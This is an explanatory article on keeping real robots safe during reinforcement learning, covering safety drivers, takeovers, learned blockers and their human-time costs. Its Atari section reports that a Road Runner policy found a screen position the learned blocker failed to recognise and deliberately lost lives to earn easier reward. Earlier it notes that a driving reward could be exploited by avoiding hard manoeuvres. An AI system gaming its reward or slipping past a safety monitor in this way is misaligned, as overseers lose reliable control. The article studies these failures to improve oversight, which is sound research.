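# Safety in real-world robot reinforcement learning: safety drivers, fallback controllers and accepted crashes

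## Why trial-and-error learning can damage a robot, and what prevention costs

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour by trying actions and adjusting towards those that earn more reward. Its best-known successes came in games such as Go and chess, where a bad move can only lose the game. On physical hardware, an arm that swings too far can strip its gears, and a car that tries an untested steering command can hit a wall or a person. Researchers who train real robots therefore take precautions. They may have a person stand by to take over, or hand control to a fallback controller, a trusted and usually hand-designed program, when danger is near. Others choose a robot and a practice ground where a crash does little harm.

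Trial-and-error learning can damage a robot because the robot can't improve without some exploration. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021), a review by Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, describes a learner as choosing between acting on what it already knows and trying something that seems worse, and may be unsafe, to find out more.

### How a car learns to stay in its lane

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) taught a modified Renault Twizy, a small electric car, to follow a lane on a private road. Its policy, the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does, was a neural network. The network took in an image from a roof camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and produced a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward at each step was forward speed, with no term for the lane itself. A safety driver watched the car and took control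 when it was about to fail, which ended the episode (one practice run) and stopped the reward.

A policy has to do well over a whole run, so RL algorithms maximise the discounted return, a sum in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Kendall and colleagues used 0.9, at which a reward 22 steps later counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one. If the car earns 1 unit per step and stays in lane indefinitely, its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. If it leaves the lane and the safety driver takes over after five steps, the return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + 0.66, or about 4.1, so leaving the lane is worse than staying in it.

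The algorithm does not have these totals in advance. A second network, the critic, estimates them: for a situation s and an action a it outputs Q(s, a), the discounted return to expect from taking a and following the policy afterwards. Training moves each estimate towards a target built from one recorded step:

target = r + γ(1 − d) Q(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next situation, and π(s′) is the policy's action there. The flag d equals 1 if the episode ended at that step and 0 otherwise. The policy shifts towards actions with high estimates.

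Kendall and colleagues added exploration noise during training, randomly disturbing the policy's commands, because a policy that never varied would yield no evidence about the alternatives. The noise drifts from step to step but tends to return to an average. Wider noise covers more situations but is harder for the safety driver to anticipate, so they had to balance coverage against predictability.

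The algorithm stored every step in a replay buffer, a record of past experience from which it drew examples repeatedly. Between episodes it ran 250 updates on 64 examples each, favouring the steps where the critic's error had been largest. Replay is valuable on hardware because the algorithm can reuse a single departure from the lane in many updates.

Finally, someone has to reset the robot, which means returning it to a state from which it can practise again. A simulator does this with a line of code, but on the road the safety driver moved the car back to the centre of the lane after every takeover.

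### Why a failure has to come first

Danger enters this calculation through the flag d. Until the buffer holds at least one step with d = 1, every target includes a share of future reward, and nothing in the data shows that steering off the road ends that reward early. Adding a huge crash penalty to the reward changes nothing at this stage, because the penalty doesn't affect the estimates until the car incurs it.

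Saunders, Sastry and colleagues state in *Trial without Error* (2017) that a model-free RL system without prior knowledge will not avoid a catastrophic action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and learned from the bad result. Model-free systems estimate the value of actions without learning to predict their consequences. They can learn from a result milder than the catastrophe if the intervention, the moment when a person or a protective controller overrides the policy, comes early enough. In the lane-following car, the safety driver took over before any collision, and the algorithm still recorded the end of the episode.

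How much a robot can learn from one bad experience also depends on what it senses. In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) trained a model race car from camera images and compared it with a version that received an estimate of its position instead. According to them, the position-based version had to bump into each object before its critic could register it. An obstacle looks much the same on camera wherever it stands, so what the car learns from hitting one applies to others.

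*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an example called "Heaven or Hell". A learner faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, with nothing to distinguish them beforehand. No algorithm can guarantee a good outcome, because the only way to learn which action is which is to try one, and that can't be undone. Theorists avoid this problem by assuming that every error is recoverable, that the learner starts with enough prior knowledge, or that it can ask for outside help. Robot builders have similar options. A car that survives its bumps makes errors recoverable, a fallback controller uses its designer's knowledge of the track, and a safety driver provides outside help.

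Asking for help only occasionally is hard to justify in general. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) multiplies together the learner's chances of avoiding catastrophe, meaning irreparable harm, at each step. A robot that is safe with probability 0.999 per step has about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps, and less than one chance in 20,000 of getting through 10,000. The paper proves that, in the worst case, an algorithm either keeps querying its mentor or is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe. It also proves that the rate of queries and the gap to the mentor's own safety record can both approach zero over time under stronger conditions. The mentor's behaviour must belong to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and advice about one situation must carry over to nearby ones. Engineers have to judge whether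 a given robot on a given track meets those conditions.

Model-based learners are a partial exception to the rule that a robot must fail before it can learn to avoid failure. Such a learner builds a predictive model of the world and plans with it. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it could explore safe regions and infer from them that an untried action would be disastrous, much as chemists avoid certain substances to which nobody has ever been exposed. But the inference depends on the model's accuracy, and a learner that has kept away from danger has little data about dangerous situations.

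### Two meanings of "catastrophe"

Researchers disagree about what they are trying to prevent. Saunders and colleagues define a catastrophic action as one that the human overseer judges unacceptable under any circumstances, including the first minute of training. A car may drive too slowly while it learns, but it may not hit a pedestrian even once.

In *RACER*, a study of fast off-road driving with a model car, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) use "catastrophe" in a more practical sense, to mean a failure that the robot cannot recover from without very expensive outside help. Their robot practises continuously and is reset externally only after such a failure. They aim to minimise the number of these failures while still learning a fast policy, and they say that full-scale autonomous driving would need a true safety constraint, which their method does not provide.

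The two definitions can classify the same event differently. If a model car rolls onto its roof in an empty field, the failure is catastrophic by the second definition, because someone must walk over and turn the car upright, but few overseers would call it unacceptable under any circumstances. If a full-sized car clips a cyclist and drives on, the failure is catastrophic by the first definition but not the second, because the car needs no reset. Counts of "catastrophic failures" can therefore be compared between studies only after checking which definition each study used.

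The distinction also explains why some researchers accept catastrophic failures during training. They usually make sure that a crash is recoverable, meaning the robot can resume practice without repair or human help, and they seldom accept injuries or wrecked machines. The model car used by Stachowicz and colleagues, for example, automatically reversed out of its collisions and kept training.

### What size and speed change

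A moving vehicle has kinetic energy ½mv², which the vehicle and whatever it hits must absorb in a crash. Kendall and colleagues' Twizy weighed 500 kg, and an episode ended if its speed exceeded 10 km/h (2.78 m/s). At that speed, the car without its driver had a kinetic energy of ½ × 500 × 2.78², or about 1,900 joules.

The FastRLAP car was a tenth-scale model limited to 4.5 metres per second outdoors. At 3 kg it would carry about 30 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a sixtieth as much. The 3 kg is an estimate between two published weights. Traxxas lists the current version of the base vehicle, the *Slash 4X4 VXL Ultimate*, at 2.28 kg. The battery is sold separately, and a research car also needs a computer and sensors. *Residual Policy Learning for Vehicle Control of Autonomous Racing Cars* (2023) gives 3.47 kg for a comparable tenth-scale car, ready to run. These weights put the energy between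 23 and 35 joules, so the exact mass makes little difference to the comparison.

| Vehicle and speed | Mass | Kinetic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Twizy at its 10 km/h training limit | 500 kg | about 1,900 J |
| Twizy at its 80 km/h top speed | 500 kg | about 123,000 J |
| Model car at its 4.5 m/s outdoor cap | 3 kg (estimate) | about 30 J |
| Model car at its mechanical top speed, nearly 30 m/s | 3 kg (estimate) | about 1,350 J |

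Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so without its speed cap the model car could carry more than two-thirds of the energy of the half-tonne Twizy at training speed. Much of the safety therefore comes from the speed limit rather than from the car's small size. The small scale also protects people and walls more than the car itself, because per kilogram the model car at 4.5 metres per second carries more than twice the energy of the Twizy at 10 km/h. Even so, *F1/10* (2019), the paper that introduced a widely used open-source car of this size, gives safe and cheap testing as the reason for the scale.

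### Why simulation does not remove the problem

A robot can instead make its mistakes in simulation, where a crash breaks nothing and resetting takes no effort. Kendall and colleagues built a driving simulator and used it to choose learning rates, the amount of noise and the rule for ending an episode. This tuning spared them failed experiments, but they then trained the policy from scratch on the real car, which still made early mistakes.

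Researchers can also train the whole policy in simulation and transfer it, but it may perform worse when it runs with real physics and sensors. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap, and its size depends on the task. Stachowicz and colleagues consider off-road driving extremely hard to simulate because the camera images, the vehicle's response and the terrain all interact. Saunders and colleagues point out that nobody can accurately simulate how a person will change strategy in response to a machine, and that safety matters most in tasks that involve people. In 2021 Brunke and colleagues still described transfer to real systems as its own research area. A policy trained in simulation may well make far fewer mistakes at first than a random one. But if it keeps learning on hardware to close the gap, it is exploring again, and the robot still needs protection.

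### The five costs of protection

Protection rarely makes the price of failure vanish. It tends to move the price elsewhere, and five costs recur whatever the robot.

1. Human time. A safety driver has to pay attention for the whole of a run, including the long stretches in which nothing goes wrong.
2. Resets. Practice stops while someone carries, drives or lifts the robot back to a usable state. An automatic reset saves the labour but still takes up the robot's practice time.
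3. Damage, to the robot, its surroundings or people. This is the cost the other four are meant to hold down.
4. Engineering of the protection. Someone must write and test the fallback controller, the collision detector or the recovery policy (a policy whose only job is to bring the robot back from a dangerous or stuck state) before the learning can begin.
5. Performance lost to caution. Brunke and colleagues note that controllers designed to stay safe in the worst case usually perform poorly, since they hold back even when conditions are good. Fast driving makes the conflict sharp, because the quickest line runs close to the edge of what the car can survive. The loss is not automatic, however. Stachowicz and Levine point out that crashes disrupt learning too and can leave the final policy slower, so a moderate amount of caution during training may pay for itself.

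## A car that learned to follow a lane under a safety driver

The Twizy in *Learning to Drive in a Day* was the first test car of Wayve, a British self-driving company that Alex Kendall co-founded in 2017. Kendall and colleagues describe the project as the first to apply deep reinforcement learning, meaning RL with multi-layer neural networks, to a real car. They credit an earlier group with teaching a vehicle to follow a GPS track, but that vehicle was rewarded for staying close to the track. The Twizy had no map and no measurement of its position in the lane, so it could learn where the lane was only from the moments when the safety driver took over.

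### The car, the road and the four tasks

Kendall and colleagues fitted the two-seat car with electric motors to work the steering and brake, and with electronics that imitated the throttle pedal. A conventional controller held the car to the target speed set by the policy. All computation, including training, ran on one onboard computer. They trained the car on a 250-metre section of road.

The safety driver could disengage the system by touching the brake, throttle or steering, switching the automation off, or pressing an emergency stop, so almost any startled reaction would count as a takeover. The 10 km/h limit meant that mistakes happened at low speed, and it also affected what the policy learned. Because the reward was forward speed, a policy without a limit would have gained by accelerating. Exceeding the limit ended the episode and cut off all further reward.

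In a simulator, episodes can follow a fixed schedule. On the road the safety driver chose what happened next from four tasks:

- *Train* ran the policy with exploration noise and updated the networks afterwards. In the earliest episodes the team skipped the updates, to collect varied experience first.
- *Test* ran the policy without noise and without learning. The team stopped the experiment when the reward in these runs no longer rose.
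- *Undo* discarded an episode and restored the networks to their state before it.
- *Done* closed the experiment at any point.

The setup needed a way to undo an episode because the safety driver sometimes had to take over to make way for other traffic, even if the car was perfectly placed in its lane. Had the algorithm kept that episode, the critic would have learned that driving in the middle of the lane ends all reward. A takeover shows only that a person intervened, so someone still has to decide whether the policy was at fault.

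### How a takeover both protects and teaches

The safety driver's takeover both prevents the accident and ends the episode. The reward is forward speed, so adding it up over time from any point until the takeover gives the distance the car drove in between. Kendall and colleagues therefore describe the value of a state as the average distance the car will travel from there before an infraction.

That description is exact only if later rewards count in full, and the discount factor of 0.9 makes them fade quickly. The paper's diagram of the control loop gives a rate of 10 Hz. If the policy acted ten times a second and the car drove near its speed limit, each step covered about 0.28 m. At a steady speed v, the discounted return up to a takeover n steps ahead is

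G = v(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

When a takeover is 8.5 m ahead, or about 31 steps, G is already 96 per cent of its value for a car that never needs one, and at 25 m it is less than one part in ten thousand below that value. The critic could therefore hardly distinguish a car that would fail in 25 m from one that would complete the road, but it could learn which actions lead to a takeover in the next two or three seconds.

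This is probably enough for lane following, since a car that always has a safe few seconds ahead of it never leaves the lane. It would work less well when a mistake causes trouble only much later, such as when a car approaches a junction in the wrong lane. Kendall and colleagues say that any larger version would have to deal with this difficulty of tracing a result back to something the car saw much earlier.

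In the team's simulator, ending episodes conservatively produced a better policy. Taking over early may therefore improve the car's learning as well as its safety, although the team did not compare cautious and relaxed drivers on the road. The team also points out a loophole in the reward. A car that could choose its own route might lengthen its runs by avoiding hard manoeuvres, such as right turns in the UK.

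### Noise that a driver can anticipate

The safety driver had to judge, several times a minute, whether an odd movement of the steering was harmless noise or the start of a departure from the lane. Kendall and colleagues generated the noise x with this rule, in which ε is a fresh random number at each step, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1:

x (next) = x + θ(μ − x) + σε

The constant σ sets the size of each random disturbance, and θ sets how strongly the noise returns to its average μ. In the simulator the best values were θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.4. With μ at zero, 40 per cent of a disturbance remains after one step and about 6 per cent after three. The typical size of the noise settles at σ/√(1 − (1 − θ)²), or 0.44, on a steering scale from −1 to 1. If θ were 0.1, 73 per cent of a disturbance would remain after three steps and the typical size would be 0.92. The car would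 then drift towards one side of the road for seconds at a time, which would look to the safety driver just like a failing policy.

Kendall and colleagues tuned the noise with the safety driver's comfort in mind. Comfort affects safety here because a driver who can't predict the car will take over either too often, which adds false failures to the record, or too late. On the road, the team adjusted the noise until the real car moved much as the simulated one had.

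The noise also faded slowly, with a half-life of 250 episodes in the simulator. At that rate, it would have lost less than a tenth of its strength over the longest run on the road, so the driver could not expect the car to drive less erratically towards the end of training.

### What the car achieved

The team trained two versions. One learned directly from camera pixels, and the other from images encoded by a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them. The autoencoder's training began with five episodes of purely random driving and continued alongside the policy's. For comparison, the team also tried random steering and a "zero policy" that drove straight ahead at constant speed.

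| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Metres per disengagement in the test | Disengagements in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none | none | none | 7.35 | 34 |
| Straight ahead | none | none | none | 22.7 | 11 |
| RL from pixels | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 143.2 | 1 |
| RL from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | none recorded | 0 |

The figures for the two untrained policies are 250 m divided by the number of disengagements. The same calculation would give 250 m for the pixel row, which had one disengagement, but the figure listed is 143.2 m. This may be the distance the car drove before the driver stepped in.

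During training, episodes ended every 8.5 m on average for the pixel version and every 17.8 m for the compressed version, though the speed limit rather than the driver may have ended some of them. Both averages are shorter than the 22.7 m of the car that simply drove straight. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*, a 2025 magazine profile, describes the prototype as "occasionally corrected by a safety driver", but at 10 km/h these distances take about three seconds and a little over six seconds.

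Most of the training time was not spent driving. The updates between episodes took about 25 seconds. The safety driver reset the car in about 10 seconds while the updates ran, so the resets added no time. Over 35 episodes, the updates took at most 15 of the 37 minutes. The 298.8 m of driving would have taken under two minutes at the speed limit. Slower driving, test runs and undone episodes may explain much of the remainder, but the paper gives no breakdown. One person can easily supervise a run of about 15 minutes, but not the much longer training that harder tasks need.

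Compressing the images matters for safety as well as for speed of learning. It reduced the number of episodes from 35 to 11, and because nearly every episode ends in a failure, the safety driver had to deal with about a third as many failures. In the simulator, compression made little difference, and the policy learned from raw pixels within 10 episodes. Kendall and colleagues attribute the contrast to the greater visual complexity of the real road.

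"Learning to Drive in a Day" reports the best performance of each model, without saying how many attempts each model had or how much the results varied, so a typical run was probably worse. Completing the 250 m road once is also weak evidence of reliability, because a car that fails at random once every 83 m on average would still complete it about one time in twenty. The version that learned from compressed images covered only 195.5 m in all its training episodes, so it must have driven at least 54 m of the test route without having practised there. It had therefore learned something general about lanes, though perhaps only about lanes that look like those on the rest of that road.

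### Whether the signal fades as the car improves

Kendall and colleagues point out a possible problem with their own reward. As the car improves, the driver intervenes less often, so the algorithm has fewer failures to learn from. Their experiment can't settle whether this matters, because training stopped before takeovers became rare. The table below shows the size of the problem, assuming, as before, a car driving at 10 km/h and making ten decisions a second.

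| Average distance between takeovers | Decisions per takeover | Driving time to collect 35 takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 m (pixel version in training) | about 31 | under 2 minutes |
| 1 km | 3,600 | 3.5 hours |
| 100 km | 360,000 | 350 hours |

A car that needs help once in 100 km is still far too unreliable to drive alone, but at that rate the safety driver must supervise ten hours of driving for each mistake the car can learn from. Driving faster would cover the distance sooner but make mistakes more dangerous.

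Two features of the method reduce the problem. Replay lets the algorithm learn from a rare takeover many times, although it does not produce new kinds of failure. Exploration noise also keeps causing takeovers after the policy has become good. This is useful on an empty road, but nobody would want to add random steering to a competent car in traffic just to produce more takeovers to learn from.

Wayve's early answer was to use more cars. In a blog post quoted by New Atlas, a technology news site, the company imagined a fleet that would start at 95 per cent of the quality of a human driver and improve online from safety-driver takeovers. A hundred cars would collect the 35 takeovers in the last row of the table in 3.5 hours, but would still need 350 hours of human attention in total.

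On balance, the objection holds. The car learns well from takeovers while it still drives badly, but most of the work in autonomous driving begins after that. The driver's two jobs also conflict, because every improvement in safety removes some of the evidence the car learns from.

### Practising on a takeover after it has happened

If takeovers are scarce, the policy has to learn more from each one. *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents TakeVLA, which rebuilds the scene around a takeover and lets the policy try again there, where a collision harms nobody. All of the work was done in the CARLA driving simulator, and the takeovers come from a rule-based program with exact knowledge of the simulated world, not from a human driver.

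The policy is a vision-language-action model. It receives a camera image and an instruction, writes a short statement of what it will do and why, and then outputs a path and a speed. It began by imitating about 3.1 million frames of the rule-based program's driving. While it drives, that program watches and steps in under any of three conditions:

- The program would slow down behind another vehicle, and the policy has failed to respond for half a second.
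- At current speeds, the car will hit something within one second.
- The car is stuck in dense traffic because it has missed its chances to change lane.

The program then drives for 2.5 seconds, and the policy learns to imitate that driving. Gao and colleagues also use the one second before the takeover. No expert action exists for that second, so they train only the model's written statement, replacing it with a warning that fits the coming takeover. Like the discounting in Kendall's method, this lets the takeover affect what the model learns about earlier moments, when the driver could still have avoided the problem.

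Reinforcement learning comes in at the last stage, which they call Scenario Dreaming. For each recorded moment the model proposes eight outputs, and a simplified simulation plays each of them forward for two seconds. At each of ten steps the policy loses reward according to its distance from the expert's path, and it loses a further 30 if the car overlaps another vehicle. If R is the total for one attempt, its advantage over the others is

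A = (R − mean of the eight totals) / (standard deviation of the eight totals)

Training makes outputs with a positive A more likely and outputs with a negative A less likely. If seven attempts score the same and the eighth ends in a collision, the failed attempt gets an A of roughly −2.5 and each of the others gets about +0.4. The model can therefore learn about several possible mistakes from one takeover, whereas the Twizy's critic had a single recorded ending to learn from.

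On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes, three rounds of training with the combined method raised the share of routes the model completed in time and without a violation from 64.84 to 73.73 per cent. Trial and error contributed little to this improvement. In the first round, the driving score, which combines route completion with respect for traffic rules, rose from 84.79 to 87.79. Imitating the takeovers accounted for 1.43 points of that gain, and Scenario Dreaming for 0.54. Scenario Dreaming improved the safety margin somewhat more, adding 0.17 seconds to the average time to collision, but the warnings from the second before the takeover added more than twice as much.

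Gao and colleagues also varied the mixture of training data. Results were best when one sample in five came from a takeover or the second before it, and worst when all of them did. A model trained only on its failures seems to lose some of its ordinary driving ability.

These results may not hold on a real road. The other vehicles in the rebuilt scenes repeat their recorded movements, so none of them brakes or swerves in response to the policy. Two seconds is also too short for a mistake that develops slowly. The program that takes over is more reliable than a person, who may react late or stop watching. The method makes the second attempt harmless, but the first still happens in a moving car, which would need a safety driver on a real road.

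### What Wayve did next

Wayve started moving the trial and error off the road almost immediately. In Sequoia Capital's November 2025 podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall recalls that in 2018 the company tested its first world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop. It had only 100,000 parameters and simulated images of 30 by 3 pixels, but the team could train a policy inside it by RL. Leaving the lane in this simulation endangered no one. According to Packt Hub, a technology site, the model learned from data that Wayve had already collected in sunny weather in Cambridge, and the resulting car could also drive in the rain.

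The next system, described in Wayve's *Learned urban driving* (2019), learned mainly by imitating 30 hours of human driving. It then drove 35 km in tests on two urban routes absent from its training data. Wayve still counted takeovers as a source of learning, treating the intervention itself as "negative reinforcement learning" and the driver's correction as an example to copy. Wayve concluded that an efficient learner needs both demonstrations and mistakes, which fits what Gao and colleagues later found about mixing the two.

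Wayve now puts much of its effort into simulation. Its generative model, GAIA, produces synthetic video of near-collisions and sudden cut-ins, which Ingenia reports are too rare or dangerous to record. Kendall told Sequoia Capital that such data recombines and magnifies real driving data but does not replace it. Other developers also use simulation. NVIDIA, for example, publishes a tool for training driving models on the simulated consequences of their own actions.

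Wayve is still interested in RL from real driving. Its advertisement for a *Research Scientist Intern, Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is for work on algorithms that learn from experience "both in simulation and the real world". This could include offline RL, which Wayve lists in another vacancy, *Machine Learning Engineer* (2025). In offline RL, the algorithm learns from recorded driving instead of trying out random actions on the road.

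Wayve still uses safety drivers. According to Ingenia, the law requires them in the cars the company has driven in London since 2020. The University of Cambridge reports that Wayve trains its models on tens of petabytes of data from its safety drivers. The algorithm on the Twizy learned from the driver's interventions but did not copy the driving that followed them, whereas ordinary human driving is now one of the main things Wayve's models learn from.

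## How much human time constant supervision takes

The Twizy's training lasted at most 37 minutes, so one attentive person could supervise all of it. Most RL takes much longer. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues tested whether a person could supervise only the first few hours and then leave the job to a program that had learned from the person's decisions. They used Atari video games instead of robots because failures in a game harm nobody and researchers can count every one. A summary published by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, compares the supervisor to the safety driver of a self-driving car.

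### From a human supervisor to a learned blocker

The Atari supervisor judged every action before the game carried it out:

1. The policy proposes an action, and the person decides whether it would be catastrophic.
2. If the action is harmless, it goes ahead. If it is catastrophic, the person blocks it and sends a safe action to the game instead.
3. After a block, the policy receives a penalty in place of the game's reward.
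4. The computer stores the situation, the proposed action and a label that records whether the person blocked it.

The team then pauses the game and uses these labels to train a "blocker", a neural network that takes in the game image and the proposed action and predicts whether the person would step in. Once the blocker does well on labelled examples kept out of its training, it takes over supervision from the person.

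The blocker gives each action a score between 0 and 1 and stops any action that scores above a threshold. With a very low threshold, it misses few catastrophes but also stops actions the policy needs. Missing a catastrophe is worse than blocking an action needlessly, so the team starts with a low threshold and raises it until the policy can learn the game.

The scheme works only if the supervisor can keep up. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down during human supervision, which isn't possible with a car in traffic.

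### Results in three games

No action in an Atari game is catastrophic, so for each game the team picked one outcome to treat as unacceptable, which a player could still avoid at the last moment. Two team members supervised for about four and a half hours per game, and the blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result under the blocker |
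|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | "Up" | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | Another choice by the policy | About 1 per 10,000 frames |

Without any supervision, the policy caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

The Pong blocker also worked on policies it had not seen in training. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs, and even by one that the team had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. A robotics laboratory might therefore need human supervision only once and then reuse the blocker, at least where the danger is as simple as crossing a fixed boundary.

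In Space Invaders, the player starts on the left. After a person had blocked its shots at the left barrier, the policy stayed to the left of that barrier and produced no examples of shots at the other two. The team estimated that collecting those examples would take 70 hours of labelling, so they changed the procedure to start some episodes in the centre or on the right. The equivalent with a robot is to place it near each hazard on purpose, which takes someone's time and adds risk.

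The blocker had a more serious weakness in Road Runner. A player who dies at the right moment repeats part of Level 1, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2, so the policy gains by losing lives. An early version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the policy learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and let the Coyote catch it there. The blocker probably failed to recognise the danger because this position looked unlike the others on the screen. Deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised policy.

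The team then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the blocker. Deaths fell from 1 per 500 frames to 1 per 10,000, compared with 1 per 200 without supervision. The remaining deaths probably happen because the policy explores at random and sometimes tries a dangerous action that the blocker wrongly allows. If that action brings extra reward, training makes the policy repeat it. The same would happen with a robot wherever a dangerous shortcut earns more reward.

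### Why the supervision could not stop

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing catastrophic actions without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner they set the penalty higher than anything the policy could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. The policy caused far fewer catastrophes than an unsupervised one, but the rate did not fall to zero in any of the three games.

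In Pong, the researchers traced the problem to forgetting. Even after mastering the game, the policy attempted a catastrophic action about once in 100 episodes. Attempts fell to 3 in 1,000 episodes when the researchers switched off learning, and stopped when they also made the policy always pick its most probable action. With learning on, the probability that the policy gave to a catastrophic action kept drifting between one in a billion and three in ten. As catastrophes became rare, the network forgot what it had learned about them and had to try them again.

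A robot that keeps learning may need supervision long after it appears competent, and if a person does the supervising, there is no set point at which they can stop.

### What rare catastrophes do to the bill

The paper estimates the human time C needed to train a blocker as

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person needs to judge one observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations the person must go through for each catastrophic one. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120:

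C = 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 15,900 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The supervisor thus judged about 20,000 observations to obtain 120 useful ones. Even that ratio was favourable, because a beginner at Pong keeps wandering into the forbidden zone. Once the policy had learned to avoid it, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the team had started with a policy that was already this careful, the same 120 examples would have cost

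C = 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 seconds

A person would have to supervise for 111 days without sleep, or 333 eight-hour working days, to teach a network where one line on the screen lies. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which Saunders and colleagues give as the limit of human speed, this would take an impractical 333 hours.

Robotics laboratories want policies that learn from few mistakes, and they often start with one trained in simulation or on human examples. Both practices make catastrophes rarer, so under the formula each labelled catastrophe takes more human time. Catastrophes that occur only late in a task add to that time. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game of many rooms, a learner might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, and the paper estimates that supervising it would take a year or more.

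Two later projects addressed different terms of the formula. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) trained blockers on only 500 to 2,000 steps of human supervision. Its model-based version caught every bad action in the test data at three of the four training sizes. But test data collected in advance can't include a trick that the policy discovers millions of frames later, as happened in Road Runner.

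Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Look Before You Leap*, lowered ρ instead. They sometimes started the simulated robot near an obstacle and hid the collision penalty during labelling so that the policy would not learn to avoid obstacles. Each label took about 0.1 seconds, and supervision lasted three hours for the simpler tasks and five for a four-legged walker.

They also found that blocking can fail when a robot needs time to stop. In one task, a sliding puck had to stay out of a forbidden area. Their version of the original blocking scheme worked when the puck could stop at once but failed when it needed 13 steps to stop from full speed, because by the time an action looked catastrophic, the puck could no longer avoid the area. Xu and colleagues solved this by using a learned model to predict several steps ahead and handing over to a planning controller if the model predicted a bad outcome.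 A car also needs distance to stop, so a blocker that judges only the current moment would often act too late.

### A real vehicle that learned from takeovers

More recent methods try to make the policy competent so quickly that a person can supervise all of its training, instead of replacing the supervisor with a blocker. In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this with a ground vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University, using a method called Human-Guided Distributional Soft Actor-Critic (H-DSAC).

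For Wayve's 2018 car, the only training signal from a takeover was the end of the reward. H-DSAC also learns from what the driver does next. At each moment of a takeover, it records the driver's action and the action the policy would have taken. Training pushes the critic's value for the driver's action towards +1 and its value for the policy's action towards −1. The method uses no other reward.

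Most driving involves no takeover, and there the critic's target is like the Twizy's but without the reward. Leaving out a small bonus for varied behaviour, it is

target = γ Q(s′, π(s′))

With a discount factor of 0.99, an action that leads to an overridden action 20 steps later gets a value of about −0.82. The policy can therefore learn to avoid the actions that lead to a mistake as well as the mistake itself. The name includes "distributional" because the critic also estimates how uncertain each value is.

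The vehicle made ten decisions a second, and the driver could take over with the steering wheel, the pedals or a button. Li and colleagues report the following progress:

- In the first 10,000 steps the vehicle moved almost at random, and the driver took over often.
- By 40,000 steps takeovers had declined. The vehicle drove straight, though its speed still fluctuated.
- Around 50,000 steps the team introduced more complex scenes, with pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles, and takeovers rose sharply for a time.
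- By 60,000 steps they were falling again, and by 80,000 the vehicle completed the route without help.

At ten steps a second, 80,000 steps take 2 hours 13 minutes. The planned total of 100,000 would take 2 hours 47 minutes, more than the "approximately two hours" in the paper. The vehicle then drove a second route it had not practised, where it passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy junction.

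This is real progress over a car that followed one lane, but the team prepared much of the task in advance. The Twizy learned from camera images, whereas the Tianjin vehicle received its offset from the lane centre, 240 distance readings to nearby obstacles, and the next 30 checkpoints along its route, all of which other software had already worked out. Some of the human time saved on supervision was therefore spent on engineering. The evidence for safety on the road is also thin, because the paper gives no collision count for the real vehicle and describes successful manoeuvres without giving a success rate.

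A supervisor who had relaxed as takeovers became rare would have been unprepared for the spike at 50,000 steps, the most dangerous part of the training.

### The comparison with unsupervised learners

Li and colleagues compared H-DSAC with learners that had no human supervisor only in simulation, where collisions do no damage. They used MetaDrive, a driving simulator with traffic, cones and other obstacles. A person supervised H-DSAC using a screen and a gaming steering wheel. SAC, PPO and DSAC are standard RL algorithms, and H-DSAC builds on DSAC.

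| Learner | Training steps | Steps driven by a person | Collisions in training | Collisions per 1,000 steps | Success on new roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-DSAC | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32 | 0.64 | 83% |
| DSAC | 1,000,000 | none | 7,440 | 7.4 | 77% |
| SAC | 1,000,000 | none | 7,940 | 7.9 | 73% |
| PPO | 1,000,000 | none | 45,120 | 45 | 44% |
| Person driving alone | none | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 | 97% |

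H-DSAC had about 230 times fewer collisions than DSAC. It trained for a twentieth as many steps and crashed about 12 times less often per step, so faster learning contributed more to safety than the supervisor's protection at any given moment. The difference in final success is less certain because the two methods' results overlap across repeated runs.

Even with supervision, there were 32 collisions in 50,000 training steps, which would be unacceptable on a public road. The person driving alone had 23 in the same number of steps, so most of the 32 may have happened because the simulator was hard and the driver was in no danger. Neither figure is good evidence of how often the real vehicle would have crashed.

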